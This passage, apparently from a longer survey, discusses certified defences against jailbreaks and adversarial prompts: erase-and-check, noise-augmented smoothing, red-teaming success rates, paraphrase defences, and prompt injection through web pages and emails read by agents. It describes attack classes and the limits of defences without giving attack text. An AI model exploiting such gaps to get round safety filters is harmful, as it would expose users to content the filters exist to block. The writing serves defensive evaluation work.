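The main difficulty with text is deciding which changes to allow. A slightly altered photograph of a violin still shows a violin, so the correct label stays the same for every permitted change. But replacing "adult" with "infant" in a question about a medication dose changes the correct answer, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. A limit on the number of changed words therefore allows some prompts that need a different answer and excludes many that have the same meaning.

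New context, such as a document or an earlier conversation, also exceeds most such limits. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that misleading context reduced coverage from 90% to 74% on average, and from 87% to 47% on targeted questions.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes erase-and-check, a certified defence for language models against harmful requests to which someone has added text. The defence runs a safety filter on the whole prompt and on every version of it with up to a set number of tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the added text is within that limit, one of these versions is the original request, so the defence rejects the prompt whenever the filter flags the original.

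The share of original requests that the filter catches is then also the certified share for extended ones. On harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard test collection, this share was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model. The defence can reject a harmless prompt if one of its shortened versions looks harmful. When it allowed for up to 20 added tokens at the end of a prompt, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless prompts.

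The certificate doesn't cover a harmful request that the filter misses even without added text, or one that has been reworded. The number of versions of a prompt that the filter has to check depends on where the added text may appear. If up to 20 of a prompt's 100 tokens may have been added, the filter has to check 21 versions when the addition is at the end and about 1,800 when it is a single block anywhere in the prompt. If the added tokens can be scattered, there are more than 10²⁰ versions, which is too many to check.

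More recent work still certifies only a bounded number of changes. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that divides a prompt into a fixed part and a part that an attacker may alter, then combines the model's responses to many versions with random pieces removed. In tests on Llama 3, the defense reduced the success rate of one class of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the system kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts. The 1.2% is a measured result for the attacks tested. The certificate covers only a limited number of changes to the alterable part, so it doesn't extend to free paraphrase.

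### Evidence from attackers

Developers also rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed search is weaker evidence because someone with more skill or time might succeed. Massena and colleagues note that more sophisticated attacks have defeated some popular defences. A robustness certificate, by contrast, rules out every attack within its permitted set.

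Anyone claiming that a system resists attack therefore has to describe the testing effort, including who the testers were, how long they had, what access and feedback they got, and how many attempts they made. Some developers give success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Suppose testers succeed on 2% of their goals at the first attempt, 10% within ten attempts and 30% within a hundred. The 2% figure alone would badly understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

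These rates aren't distribution-free certificates, because the testers are not a random sample of future attackers and each attempt may build on the last. A company could certify a narrower claim by freezing an automated attacker, allowing it 100 attempts per goal, and counting each goal as one case, with a loss of 1 if any attempt succeeds. If the attacker failed on all 59 randomly drawn goals, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that this attacker succeeds on at most 5% of such goals within 100 attempts. Another attacker, or the same one with 1,000 attempts per goal, could have a much higher success rate.

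Results also transfer poorly between models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested a defence that paraphrases each prompt. It reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Mistral-7B the rate was higher with the defence (60%) than without it (50%). These figures are provisional because they depend on a simple rule-based judge, and the same study found that the ranking of models changes with how success is measured. Any certificate for a frozen attacker would also inherit the errors of its judge.

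### The value for ordinary users

Someone who asks the assistant about a dose wants a correct answer and isn't searching for a prompt that fails. For such users, the average over ordinary traffic is the relevant starting point, subject to the limits for groups and individuals described earlier. Zargarbashi and colleagues similarly argue for their proxy on the grounds that most inputs are probably clean, so computing the full certificate for every input is wasteful.

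A small number of attackers also changes the overall average very little. If 1% of prompts are hostile and all of them cause failures, as do 5% of the other prompts, the overall risk is 5.95%. That figure is a reasonable guide when harm grows with the number of failures, as with wrong answers to everyday questions, but not when a single successful attack can do great harm, because the loss is at most 1 for any failure, however serious.

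Ordinary users can also be exposed to attacks when an assistant reads web pages or emails, because strangers may have written some of that text to mislead the system. The full input is then unlike the calibration data, even if the user's request is typical of it. Rahman and colleagues' limits on altered fields in an agent's tool calls address this situation, but an attacker who sees how the gate responds and adapts the text can break the exchangeability that those limits depend on.
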